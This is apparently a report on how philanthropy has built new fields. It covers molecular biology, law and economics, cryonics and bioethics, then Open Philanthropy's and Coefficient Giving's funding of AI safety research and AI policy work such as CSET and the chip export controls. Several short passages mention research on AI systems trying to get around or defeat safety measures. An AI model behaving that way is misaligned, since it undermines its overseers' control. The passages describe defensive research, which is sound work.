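Warren Weaver, a mathematician, became the Rockefeller Foundation's director for the natural sciences in 1932. He believed that the instruments and methods of physics and chemistry could answer questions about living things that biologists had not been able to study. From 1933 he chose projects to fit this plan and looked for people to carry them out. His staff persuaded physicists and chemists to take up biological problems, and made major grants to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the universities of Copenhagen and Uppsala, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. FreakTakes' *Turning Risk Appetite into Impact*, an admiring essay from May 2026, estimates that about 80% of his division's budget went to this field for roughly two decades.

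Much of the money bought instruments, including electron microscopes and ultracentrifuges, which separate proteins by spinning them. The largest machine was a cyclotron, a particle accelerator, at the University of California. *1940 Rockefeller Foundation* (2013) records that the foundation gave $1,150,000 for it in 1940 and counted the grant under experimental biology. The foundation also gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $200,000 for biological engineering that year.

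Fellowships mattered because scientists had to travel to learn how to use new instruments. Rheinberger (2012) explains in *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* that only a few laboratories had each new instrument, and often only the team that built it could run it. The foundation paid for young Europeans to spend a year in leading laboratories, and for international workshops and conferences.

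Results came slowly. Many key experiments failed or barely worked in the first five years, and the field had no name until Weaver called it "molecular biology" in 1938. James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953, twenty years after the programme began. By then Weaver had drawn up a plan to move the foundation's money into agriculture, because the federal government had become the main funder of basic medical research. CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations* says this happened against his advice.

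### Who made molecular biology?

Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits the foundation with establishing the field "almost singlehandedly". According to a count in FreakTakes, 15 of the 18 Nobel Prizes awarded for molecular biology by 1965 went to people the foundation had supported, on average about two decades before the prize.

The count is less impressive than it looks because the Rockefeller and Carnegie philanthropies paid for most academic research in the United States before the Second World War. A gifted biologist of that generation was likely to have taken Rockefeller money at some point, whether or not the money changed their work.

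The historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged the foundation's reputation in 1982. García Deister (2011) recounts in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* that Abir-Am accepted that Weaver's grants sped the adoption of physical techniques in biology. But she argued that they did not produce the discipline that emerged in the 1960s, after the war had changed who paid for science and what they wanted from it. Four historians published separate replies. One of them, Edward Yoxen, argued that by selecting problems and methods, the foundation had changed what biologists would accept as an explanation. Kohler later described Weaver as less interested in particular problems than in helping people who worked across disciplines.

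In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod published a model of how bacteria switch genes on and off. García Deister warns that historians often present it as the answer to one of the fundamental problems the foundation had set out to solve, which makes the original plan look more far-sighted than it may have been.

Rheinberger points to two other causes. Scientists left Europe as fascism spread, among them Max Delbrück and Salvador Luria, and governments built molecular biology institutes from about 1960. These causes are hard to separate from the foundation's work, because it helped many of the refugees settle and gave Delbrück a fellowship. The safest conclusion, which Abir-Am and her opponents share, is that Rockefeller money made biology molecular sooner. It remains unclear whether the discipline would have formed without that money.

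### Olin and law and economics

Law and economics uses economic reasoning to work out what legal rules do and which ones are worth having. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Aaron Director, one of its founders, came there with Volker Fund money arranged by the economist Friedrich Hayek. Muehlhauser takes most of the story from Steven Teles's 2008 history of the conservative legal movement.

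For years, Henry Manne, an academic who was unusually good at raising money, did the most to expand the field of law and economics. He ran seminars lasting several weeks that taught economics to law professors, and started the first law and economics centre, in Miami. A fellowship programme paid for economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows found academic jobs. Manne also taught economics to judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended his courses, including the future Supreme Court justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas.

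The John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative funder, learned of law and economics through Henry Manne. In the early 1980s it began paying for programmes, and sometimes centres, in the field at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt they had to keep up, and eight more opened Olin programmes between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations gave the field at least $4.45 million from 1985 to 1989, worth over $9 million in 2017 prices. Olin remained its leading philanthropic funder for more than a decade afterwards.

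Olin therefore arrived some thirty years after the field began, when law and economics was already entering the academic mainstream but was securely established in only a few schools. Olin's money made its place in law schools permanent. The ideas had also been unusually easy to develop. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, compared early work in the field to "knocking over Coke bottles with a baseball bat", and recalled that leading law reviews had accepted articles within four days of the first idea.

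Historians seem to argue less about credit here. Muehlhauser, who wanted to spend under ten hours on the case, found that other histories broadly agreed with Teles. But little in Teles's account suggests that money was enough. Professors and judges came to Manne's seminars because they found them stimulating, and the professional network was a by-product. Teles also warns against copying the organisations that conservatives built, because those organisations addressed weaknesses particular to conservatives in the law.

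### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after medicine has failed them, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. It began in the 1960s, and by 2015 companies had preserved only about 250 people. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom. He and a few others had promoted it since the mid-1980s, but the national nanotechnology programme that President George W. Bush created in 2003 largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

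Philanthropists did much to keep both fields alive. Muehlhauser suspects that the advocates' behaviour held the fields back. They wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of the cryobiologists and chemists whose help they most needed. Those scientists resented the publicity, and some wrongly assumed that it had brought in a lot of money.

Resentment of cryonics turned into a campaign against it. Mike Darwin, a cryonicist whose account may be biased, says that cryobiologists changed the rules of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out, asked a California regulator to investigate them, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own.

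Muehlhauser says he is very unsure whether any of this mattered. Both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims looked doubtful. If so, more courtesy would have prevented some quarrels but would not have made the fields grow.

### Students, posts and recognition

Money can draw students into a new subject quickly, but they stay only if someone offers them jobs. Universities seldom create permanent jobs in a subject that only its donors value. Weaver complained in 1938 that able young physicists were interested in biophysics, but that it had too little recognition to offer "a reasonable chance for a permanent job". The historian Lily Kay quotes his remark in *Molecules, Cells, and Life*.

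Bioethics overcame this obstacle with help from the state. From the late 1960s through the 1970s, philanthropists and other early funders spent $10–20 million on research centres, visiting scholars and conferences. The American Medical Association had largely left ethics to each doctor's conscience, so when government commissions and courts needed experts, they turned to the bioethicists. In 1983 only 4.3% of the larger hospitals in a national survey had an ethics committee. A presidential commission then published a model law for setting them up, and two years later the figure was 60%. None of the 94 medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% did by 1984. Muehlhauser thinks the funders did the obvious things and were lucky that so much came of them.

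The John A. Hartford Foundation deliberately sought recognition for geriatric medicine. By 2012 it had made 560 grants, worth $451 million, to build up the field in the United States. Some of its grantees worked to get questions about older patients into medical licensing exams, which gave schools a reason to teach the subject even without Hartford's money.

Kay gives American biophysics as one important exception. Its instruments transformed biology, even though the field had few departments, journals or endowed chairs until well into the 1950s.

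A field that succeeds also risks taking on its donors' purposes. In a later book on Caltech and the Rockefeller Foundation, Kay argues, according to the summary on AbeBooks, that leading scientists and their funders steered biology "toward a preconceived vision of science and society". Historians have also debated whether Weaver's policies concentrated power unfairly and let promising research lapse.

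Conservative lawyers had a cruder version of the problem. Their first public-interest law firms relied on local businesspeople, who tended to abandon free-market principles when government intervention would help their own companies. In 1980 a report by Michael Horowitz for the Scaife Foundation criticised this dependence, among other things. Many donors took the advice and moved their money to new organisations. The donors discovered the fault because they were willing to commission harsh criticism of their own grants.

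### AI risk beside the older cases

AI risk at first looked rather like cryonics, because MIRI won a popular following before it had much technical work to show established researchers. Campos and Schiff note the criticism that only a minority of people at MIRI and Bostrom's institute had a background in technical AI research. The field escaped the isolation of cryonics partly because prominent computer scientists joined in from 2015. Like bioethics, it also had the advantage that its question belonged to no established discipline, as Karnofsky had found, so it faced no equivalent of the cryobiologists defending their territory.

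AI safety has since gained recognition from governments as well as universities. Campos and Schiff trace how terms such as "alignment", which MIRI and Bostrom's institute emphasised early on, entered mainstream research and policy. They also mention the AI safety institute that the American government set up. Jobs are easier to find than they were for Weaver's physicists. Fellowships and university centres provide some, and AI companies also hire safety researchers.

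AI safety is at least as much at risk of capture by its funders as molecular biology was. It depends heavily on one funder, and Campos and Schiff report the criticism that it is a "near-monoculture". Safety researchers can only partly test their ideas, whereas the molecular biologists Weaver funded could test theirs in the laboratory, whatever the foundation thought of them.

The largest difference between these earlier fields and AI safety is the role of industry. In Weaver's day, companies and governments also spent more on research than foundations did, but mostly on their own projects, which left foundations to fund academic science. AI companies spend their money on the technology that safety researchers are trying to make safe. Anthropic's stock market offering alone raised dozens of times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

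This also makes it harder for a donor to leave. Weaver could move on to agriculture because the government wanted more molecular biology and would pay for it. AI companies want systems that follow instructions, so they will pay for some safety research, but they have less reason to fund work that might delay a product. Muehlhauser saw a similar limit in the rise of free-market economics, which spread partly because its policies suited the rich people and businesses that funded it.

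FreakTakes urges the OpenAI Foundation and other new AI donors to find several people like Weaver and let each concentrate on one very young field. It suggests subjects that universities and investors neglect, such as new instruments for biology. A patient donor could still be the main funder in such a field, as Rockefeller was in the 1930s. In AI safety, a donor who follows Weaver's example has to compete with AI companies for researchers.

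## Paying for AI safety research in and around universities

Berger recalls that when Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety, the field was so small that most of the money went to young research centres and to programmes that brought in new people. Open Philanthropy wanted the subject to become an ordinary part of computer science, so it put much of its early effort into universities. By 2026 its largest research grants were going to independent nonprofits, which can hire faster and pay more than universities.

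### A centre at Berkeley

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy granted the University of California, Berkeley, $5,555,550 over five years to open the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). It held no competition and chose Stuart Russell to lead the centre because it knew of no other mainstream academic as senior who focused as much on the risks it was worried about. Russell had also co-written one of the most widely used AI textbooks, which made it harder to dismiss AI risk as a concern only of people outside the field.

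CHAI planned to study how AI systems could learn what people value, for example from text and video of human behaviour. Open Philanthropy hoped that students curious about safety would find people there to discuss it with, and that some would make safety research their career.

Russell already had $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American military's research agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. He had plans for most of that money, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without much more funding. Few other grants in this history have such strong evidence that they made a difference. But Russell had applied for $7–10 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the American government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, so a centre might have opened later anyway.

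Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CHAI in 2021 with almost $12 million over five more years. CHAI had trouble hiring through the university, and a separate charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, employed machine learning researchers to work with CHAI. Open Philanthropy paid for that too, with a $705,000 grant.

### Academics review MIRI

Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, also in August 2016, was for only $500,000 and followed a much longer investigation. MIRI worked outside universities on abstract mathematical questions that few academics had studied. Open Philanthropy could not tell how good the work was, so it asked for five of MIRI's best recent papers and results. Four were about how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like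 itself.

Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers of MIRI's research. Four of its own technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, also reviewed papers. Nobody outside Open Philanthropy reviewed the fifth result, on "logical induction", because MIRI had not yet written it up. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research.

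Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one paper impressed its reviewer. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

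MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, the reviewers would probably not be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for. That may have been true, but it left Open Philanthropy with no outside test that MIRI would have accepted as decisive. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) nonetheless called the reviews a very valuable record of how experts had responded.

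Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but settled on $500,000, which it thought best signalled its mixed opinion. It credited MIRI with describing, as early as 2001, the problem of giving AI the right values, and thought the field needed some people who expected standard methods to fail.

The grants then grew quickly. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Most of its advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. Good Ventures lists another $2,652,500 over two years, awarded in 2019. A 2020 grant of $7,703,750 over two years included $1.46 million from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Together with the remainder of the 2019 grant, it gave MIRI $4.38 million a year,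 roughly 60% of its predicted budget (MIRI 2020).

Open Philanthropy set the amount of its 2020 grant to MIRI by combining the judgements of a committee on effective altruism, and its view of the pros and cons had changed little. MIRI had kept most of its new research private since 2018, so outside academics could not easily have repeated the 2016 review. Annual support had grown almost ninefold in four years, apparently more because Open Philanthropy trusted MIRI's people than because it had reassessed their work.

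### Fellowships for doctoral students

From 2018 to 2022, Open Philanthropy also chose a small class of doctoral students in machine learning each year and promised them up to five years of support. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) advertised a stipend of $40,000 a year plus tuition and fees.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | $1.2 million |
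| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | $2.3 million |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | $2.3 million |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | $1.0 million |
| 2022 | 11 | – | $1.8 million |

Open Philanthropy reported four fellows for 2021 but profiled five. The five classes of fellows cost less than $9 million in total. The Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five fellows in 2022.

The selection criteria stayed the same throughout. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) lists academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making AI's long-term effects a central focus of research. Fellows did not have to work on safety, and one of Open Philanthropy's AI staff wrote that most of them were not "AI safety" researchers. Open Philanthropy hoped that very able people who thought about the long term, and met others who did, would find useful questions for themselves.

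Some fellows became professors. Chris Maddison, from the class of 2018, was helping to supervise another fellow at the University of Toronto by the time Open Philanthropy announced the class of 2020. Aditi Raghunathan joined the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University. Dan Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, Adam Gleave co-founded the research nonprofit FAR.AI, and Ethan Perez joined Anthropic to work on safety. Others helped make AI more powerful. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells language models, and Noam Brown joined OpenAI and helped develop its reasoning models.

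These careers are weak evidence that the programme worked, because Open Philanthropy picked people who were likely to do well without it. When it chose the first class, Brown had already built the first AI to beat top players at no-limit poker, and Maddison had helped found DeepMind's AlphaGo project. Hendrycks was working on safety before the fellowship. The programme's value depends on how many fellows took up safety because of it, and a list of jobs can't show that.

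Most of the 2018 fellows described their research in ordinary machine learning terms. Most of the 2022 class were working on safety or on aligning AI with human values, according to the profiles Open Philanthropy published. At least four of the eleven fellows in that class had worked at CHAI or had its founders as supervisors. Open Philanthropy may have become choosier about the topic, but it could do so only because enough strong students now wanted to work on safety.

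### Calls for proposals

Unlike a fellowship, which supports a person, a call for proposals lets a funder choose the research questions. Open Philanthropy contributed to the Future of Life Institute's competition in 2015 and ran its own call in October 2021. It invited projects on deep learning systems in areas such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years.

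Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) was far bigger, with expected spending of about $40 million over five months, and more if enough good applications came in. It listed 21 research areas and marked the funder's favourites, including tests of whether safety measures still work when an AI system tries to get around them. Open Philanthropy admitted that the list leaned towards subjects its own evaluators knew.

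Applicants first submitted 300 words, and Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks. It invited promising applicants to send full plans and budgets, and hoped to decide about two months after that. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for computing alone, a single project, a new professor's laboratory or a new institute.

The winners included established academics. Huan Sun, a computer scientist, won two grants, according to Granted AI's *AI safety research attracts funding from Open Philanthropy* (2025). FAR.AI has also passed on funds from a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant to academics and independent researchers. It considers only people whom experts have nominated because it has little capacity to evaluate applications, according to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*.

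One of the clearest results came from Stanford University, where Percy Liang created Cybench with support from Open Philanthropy. Developers and government institutes use this test to measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks before it is released. A university group could build the test without training a large model of its own.

### A partnership with the government

University departments value NSF grants, which carry a prestige that a private foundation cannot supply. In 2023 the agency, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures planned to award $20 million over two years through a joint programme, in grants of up to $1.5 million each (NSF, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023). Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million.

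Open Philanthropy gave up control by funding research through the NSF. Applicants wrote up to 15 pages with four compulsory sections, and the NSF returned any proposal that lacked one of them. Only American institutions could apply. The rules excluded work that made systems safer just by making them more accurate. They also excluded work on protecting systems against attackers, which Open Philanthropy encouraged in its own 2025 call for proposals.

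In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to eleven projects. Several were about self-driving cars, robots or power grids, and the agency mentioned ChatGPT in describing only one, at Harvard. These are real safety problems, but most are not closely related to the catastrophic risks that drew Open Philanthropy into the field. The partnership probably did more to make safety a respectable subject for grant applications than to answer the questions that most worried Open Philanthropy.

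### Why money moved outside

Universities still win grants. In December 2025, the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant to boost AI safety* (2025) announced a grant of $412,500 over two years. But Coefficient's largest recent grants have gone elsewhere, and several features of academic life help explain why.

A university takes months to approve a new post, and its pay scales and job titles suit professors and students better than software engineers. Academics also need to publish steadily to get jobs and promotions, which favours novel results over patient engineering or repeating an old test on a new model. A doctorate takes about five years, and AI companies may release several generations of models in that time.

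Experiments on large models require expensive chips or large payments to the companies that run the models. Those companies also compete for staff, and may offer a student earning $40,000 a year many times as much. Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries. A nonprofit can usually raise a salary with its board's approval, while a university has to consider what it pays everyone else.

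The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford is the best-known case of friction between a university and a privately funded group. It closed on 16 April 2024, after 19 years. According to Anders Sandberg's history of the institute, the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, so it could not replace researchers who left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts.

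Sandberg blames a clash between a group that liked to move fast and a faculty with rigid rules. He reports that it took 308 emails before the institute could spend one small grant that the funder and the university had both already approved. He concedes that the institute put too little effort into its relations with the faculty. Sandberg worked there and tells one side of the story, and Oxford has explained little in public.

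The closure therefore does not prove that such work cannot survive in a university. CHAI had a firmer base because its founders were professors in ordinary departments, who would keep their posts whatever happened to the centre. But a funder that had watched the institute shrink for four years while money was available had a strong reason to prefer organisations that control their own hiring.

### The grants of 2026

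In July 2026 Coefficient made its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, to Resolution, a nonprofit that had opened the month before. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, leads Resolution. The grant is about 29 times what Berkeley received to open CHAI. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) compares it with Elon Musk's gifts to OpenAI when OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which came to about a quarter as much.

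Resolution will use AI for part of the mathematical work of finding more reliable ways to align AI systems, or of showing why that is hard. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is the base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. It will pay well above academic and nonprofit levels but will not match the equity that leading AI companies offer. It contrasts its plans with research at "academic speed".

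Coefficient took six weeks from the first conversation to confirm the grant. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had used eight outside reviewers and 100 hours of Dewey's time to decide on a $500,000 grant to MIRI. Irving had a longer record in mainstream AI research than MIRI's staff, and the conditions on the last third of the money provide some protection. Still, Resolution has no other funder, so for now no one else with money at stake is checking Coefficient's judgement.

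Coefficient Giving also committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which develops precautions meant to work even if an AI system is trying to defeat them. The British institute had already taken up this line of research. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI's progress, will use its $68 million grant to roughly triple its capacity and study the economics of AI. The grant is more than double what Coefficient gave Epoch over the previous four years. AI companies have less reason to pay for the outside view of their systems that Redwood and Epoch both provide.

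The $10 million institute for mathematicians is more like CHAI. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, has won the Fields Medal, and his standing is supposed to attract other mathematicians, much as Russell's was supposed to attract computer scientists.

### Was a field built?

Far more people work on AI safety now than in 2016. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field's staff and funding, estimated that it had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, including about 600 in technical work. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found about 30,000 articles related to AI safety published from 2017 to 2022. Annual output roughly quadrupled in that time, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research.

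The Observatory defined safety broadly, so its 30,000 articles include work by many researchers who have probably never met an effective altruist or applied to one for money. McAleese counted a few hundred people, mainly in the smaller community that works on catastrophic risk. Philanthropists paid for much of that community's work outside the AI companies, and the community would surely be smaller without them. They deserve much less credit for the broader academic subject, which grew along with machine learning and with public alarm about its failures.

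Governments and companies now pay for some of the narrower work too. Britain's AISI has awarded 60 grants through its Alignment Project, whose funding has reached £27 million. The project's backers include Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and philanthropies. Some of this money might have come after ChatGPT even if Open Philanthropy had never made a grant, but the people who could use it would have been harder to find. The strongest case that philanthropy made a difference comes from the years before 2022, when a professor as prominent as Russell could not find enough money elsewhere to open a centre.

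## Paying for AI policy: CSET and what followed

Open Philanthropy's largest early grant for AI risk paid for advice to governments, not for research on AI systems. In January 2019 it gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank that studies how new technologies affect security, beginning with AI. The grant was about ten times what Berkeley had received to open CHAI. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* put Open Philanthropy's AI giving up to then at more than $110 million, so the CSET grant made up about half of the total.

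### A think tank for security officials

Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant, told Inside Philanthropy that there was a lot of demand in Washington for advice on AI policy. The idea for the centre came from Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Defence and intelligence officials told Open Philanthropy that he was credible and well informed. He had also worked for years in global health, and Open Philanthropy believed he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good.

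*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains why Open Philanthropy made the grant. If AI kept advancing, governments would face more decisions about funding and regulating it, and nobody could foresee the details. Open Philanthropy wanted officials to have good advisers before they had to make those decisions.

It also thought national security officials were too inclined to equate technological superiority with security. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, had made this argument in a report, *Technology Roulette*, which Open Philanthropy had paid to publicise. Being ahead of a rival does not prevent accidents, and a race for the lead may make them more likely or tempt a country to strike first while it still can.

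This helps explain why CSET worked on security in general. Defence officials already saw accidents and arms races as dangers, but in 2019 few of them would probably have read work from a centre devoted to the risk of human extinction. Matheny's founding team also suited this audience. It included a CIA specialist in Chinese technology, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court and a former Pentagon planner of cyber policy. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, came from Open Philanthropy itself.

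Open Philanthropy thought that useful advice might not yet be possible because so little was known about advanced AI. It also thought that the attention CSET drew to the subject might lead to the premature regulation that Karnofsky had worried about in 2016. The plan depended heavily on Matheny, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

Matheny left for the White House in March 2021. Open Philanthropy had little reason to see this as a failure, since one of CSET's stated goals was to prepare people for important government jobs. Open Philanthropy had given CSET another $8 million that January, and in August it added $38.9 million over three years. CSET announced the increase as $42 million and put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million.

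### From a grant to a government job

Because CSET had long grants, it didn't have to bid for short contracts, and its researchers could choose their subjects and spend time collecting data. By the time of the 2021 increase, it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. Its staff also briefed officials in person and gave them a list of practical options for each problem.

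As evidence of its influence, CSET points to citations of its work by the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and others. Citations are weak evidence, because officials often look for research that supports what they already intend to do. Staff who move into government matter more, because they can raise an idea in the meeting where colleagues are making the decision, whereas officials may not read a report in time. By 2021 former CSET staff worked in Congress, the White House science office and the National Security Council, which coordinates the president's foreign and defence policy.

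### The chip controls

The best-known test of CSET's influence is the export controls that the Commerce Department issued on 7 October 2022. They limited China's ability to buy certain advanced chips and to make its own, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). AI companies train their largest models on many thousands of such chips. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) makes the boldest claim about the controls, that they showed every sign of CSET's careful direction.

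*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021), a CSET brief from that January, noted that China could not make the most advanced chips without machines from the United States and a few allies. If those countries refused to sell the machines, China would have to keep buying finished chips from them. The same countries could then refuse to sell chips for weapons or mass surveillance while still selling them for peaceful commercial uses.

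Two months later NSCAI, a commission set up by Congress, gave similar advice. Its *Blueprint for Action* (2021) urged the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to block China from buying the best machines for printing circuits onto chips, and two of its endnotes cite Khan. Matheny was a member of the commission, so it was not entirely independent of CSET.

Some of the people who wrote the rules came from CSET. Ben Buchanan, who had directed a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that a small group arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI. He names five people, and three of them, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Buchanan himself, came from CSET. He says many of them had developed the theory in print in 2019 and 2020.

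The Carnegie Endowment (2026), whose researchers interviewed many Biden officials, broadly supports this account, but describes several other causes:

- The Pentagon worried that China's military was catching up.
- The Treasury held the rules back for months. Its officials expected China to catch up anyway and preferred to keep it dependent on American technology.
- Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lobbied hard against the plan.
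- President Biden settled the argument in the NSC's favour.
- The timing owed something to chance. China held military exercises around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited in August 2022, and one official said this "enabled us to pull the trigger".

American policy was also moving toward tighter chip controls before CSET existed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates that effort to 2018, and in 2019 the first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to stop the sale of an advanced machine to a Chinese firm.

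The rules also went well beyond Khan's advice. He had wanted to let most commercial chip sales continue and to avoid acting alone where China could buy elsewhere. The Commerce Department restricted the chips themselves and acted before its allies had agreed to match it. JD Supra reported that Alan Estevez, the official in charge, expected a deal with them soon. Khan was by then working on the policy at the White House, so he may have come to favor stricter controls himself.

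CSET's former staff therefore supplied much of the reasoning and pushed it through a reluctant government. That is a great deal of influence for a think tank less than four years old. But there is no good evidence that CSET as an institution, or its funder, directed the policy, and some kind of control would probably have come without them, though perhaps later or in a narrower form. Buchanan is a useful witness to events inside the White House, but he is proud of the result and may overrate his group's part in it.

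It is harder to say whether Open Philanthropy got what it wanted. It was worried about arms races, and its case for the grant had warned against the single-minded pursuit of superiority, yet it had helped train some of the people who designed the American strategy for winning such a race. The Biden administration replaced the older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead of China in chips with that of keeping as large a lead as possible. Supporters can answer that a larger lead gives American developers more time to be careful. Buchanan says that a lead provides time and is useless if the time is wasted, but he was mainly urging defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster.

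The influence has also proved fragile. In its last days the Biden administration published the "AI diffusion rule", which would have regulated chip exports to most of the world (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The second Trump administration abandoned it. By the summer of 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was negotiating directly with the president, and a former official told The Wire China (2025) that export controls "aren't in vogue". Open Philanthropy kept funding work on export controls. In May 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology announced that it would use Open Philanthropy's money to study how smugglers get around the rules (IST, 2025).

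### RAND, GovAI and Horizon

Matheny left government in 2022 to run RAND, a much older think tank that does most of its work for the American government. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023, largely for work on AI and other new technologies. That October, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI systems to report to the government. RAND had a key role in drafting it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). Shortly before the order was issued, Matheny told staff that RAND's analyses had informed both the order and new export controls. A RAND spokesman replied that the organisation exists to do research and share it. Advising officials is a think tank's job, but donors can affect which questions its researchers study.

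The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which grew out of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, focuses more on training people to research AI policy. Toner studied Chinese AI in Beijing as a GovAI affiliate before she joined CSET.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits fellows with technical knowledge, trains them and pays them while they work for a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. Its co-founder and its senior director for programmes both came from CSET, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy gave $2.9 million to start Horizon and Good Ventures gave it another $11.8 million in 2023.

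Congressional offices have small staffs and a wide range of subjects to cover, so they welcome a free expert. Many fellows also receive job offers from their hosts, which can make a temporary placement permanent. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

Some fellows have worked on policies that many effective altruists favour. Horizon's profiles describe one who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Many Republicans favoured a tough line on China without any persuasion from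 fellows.

### Politico's investigation

These placements became a public controversy in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarises the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main allies on AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI developers. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the defence, state and homeland security departments.

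The arrangement was legal, because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay people who work temporarily in government. Critics told Politico that paying fellows this way was still a conflict of interest, and feared that the fellows would focus Congress on distant catastrophes rather than on rules that would restrain AI companies now. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight has since similarly argued that fellows should not work on policies in which their funders have an interest.

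Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered that Horizon was a separate organisation and that Open Philanthropy had no say in screening, training or placing Horizon's fellows. According to The New American, a conservative magazine, he added that Horizon's founders had first run the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up their own legal entity. Horizon says it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and leaves the fellows' work to their hosts. Some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

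These replies answer the suggestion that Open Philanthropy instructed the fellows, for which Politico's critics had little evidence. They are less convincing about influence in general. A funder does not need to choose the fellows itself if it has already chosen the people who select them. Someone who has spent years thinking about AI catastrophe is also likely to raise the subject at work without prompting.

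Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022, according to Lazzaro. That was almost six times what Good Ventures gave Horizon the following year. But Horizon's fellows already work in the offices where lobbyists have to ask for meetings.

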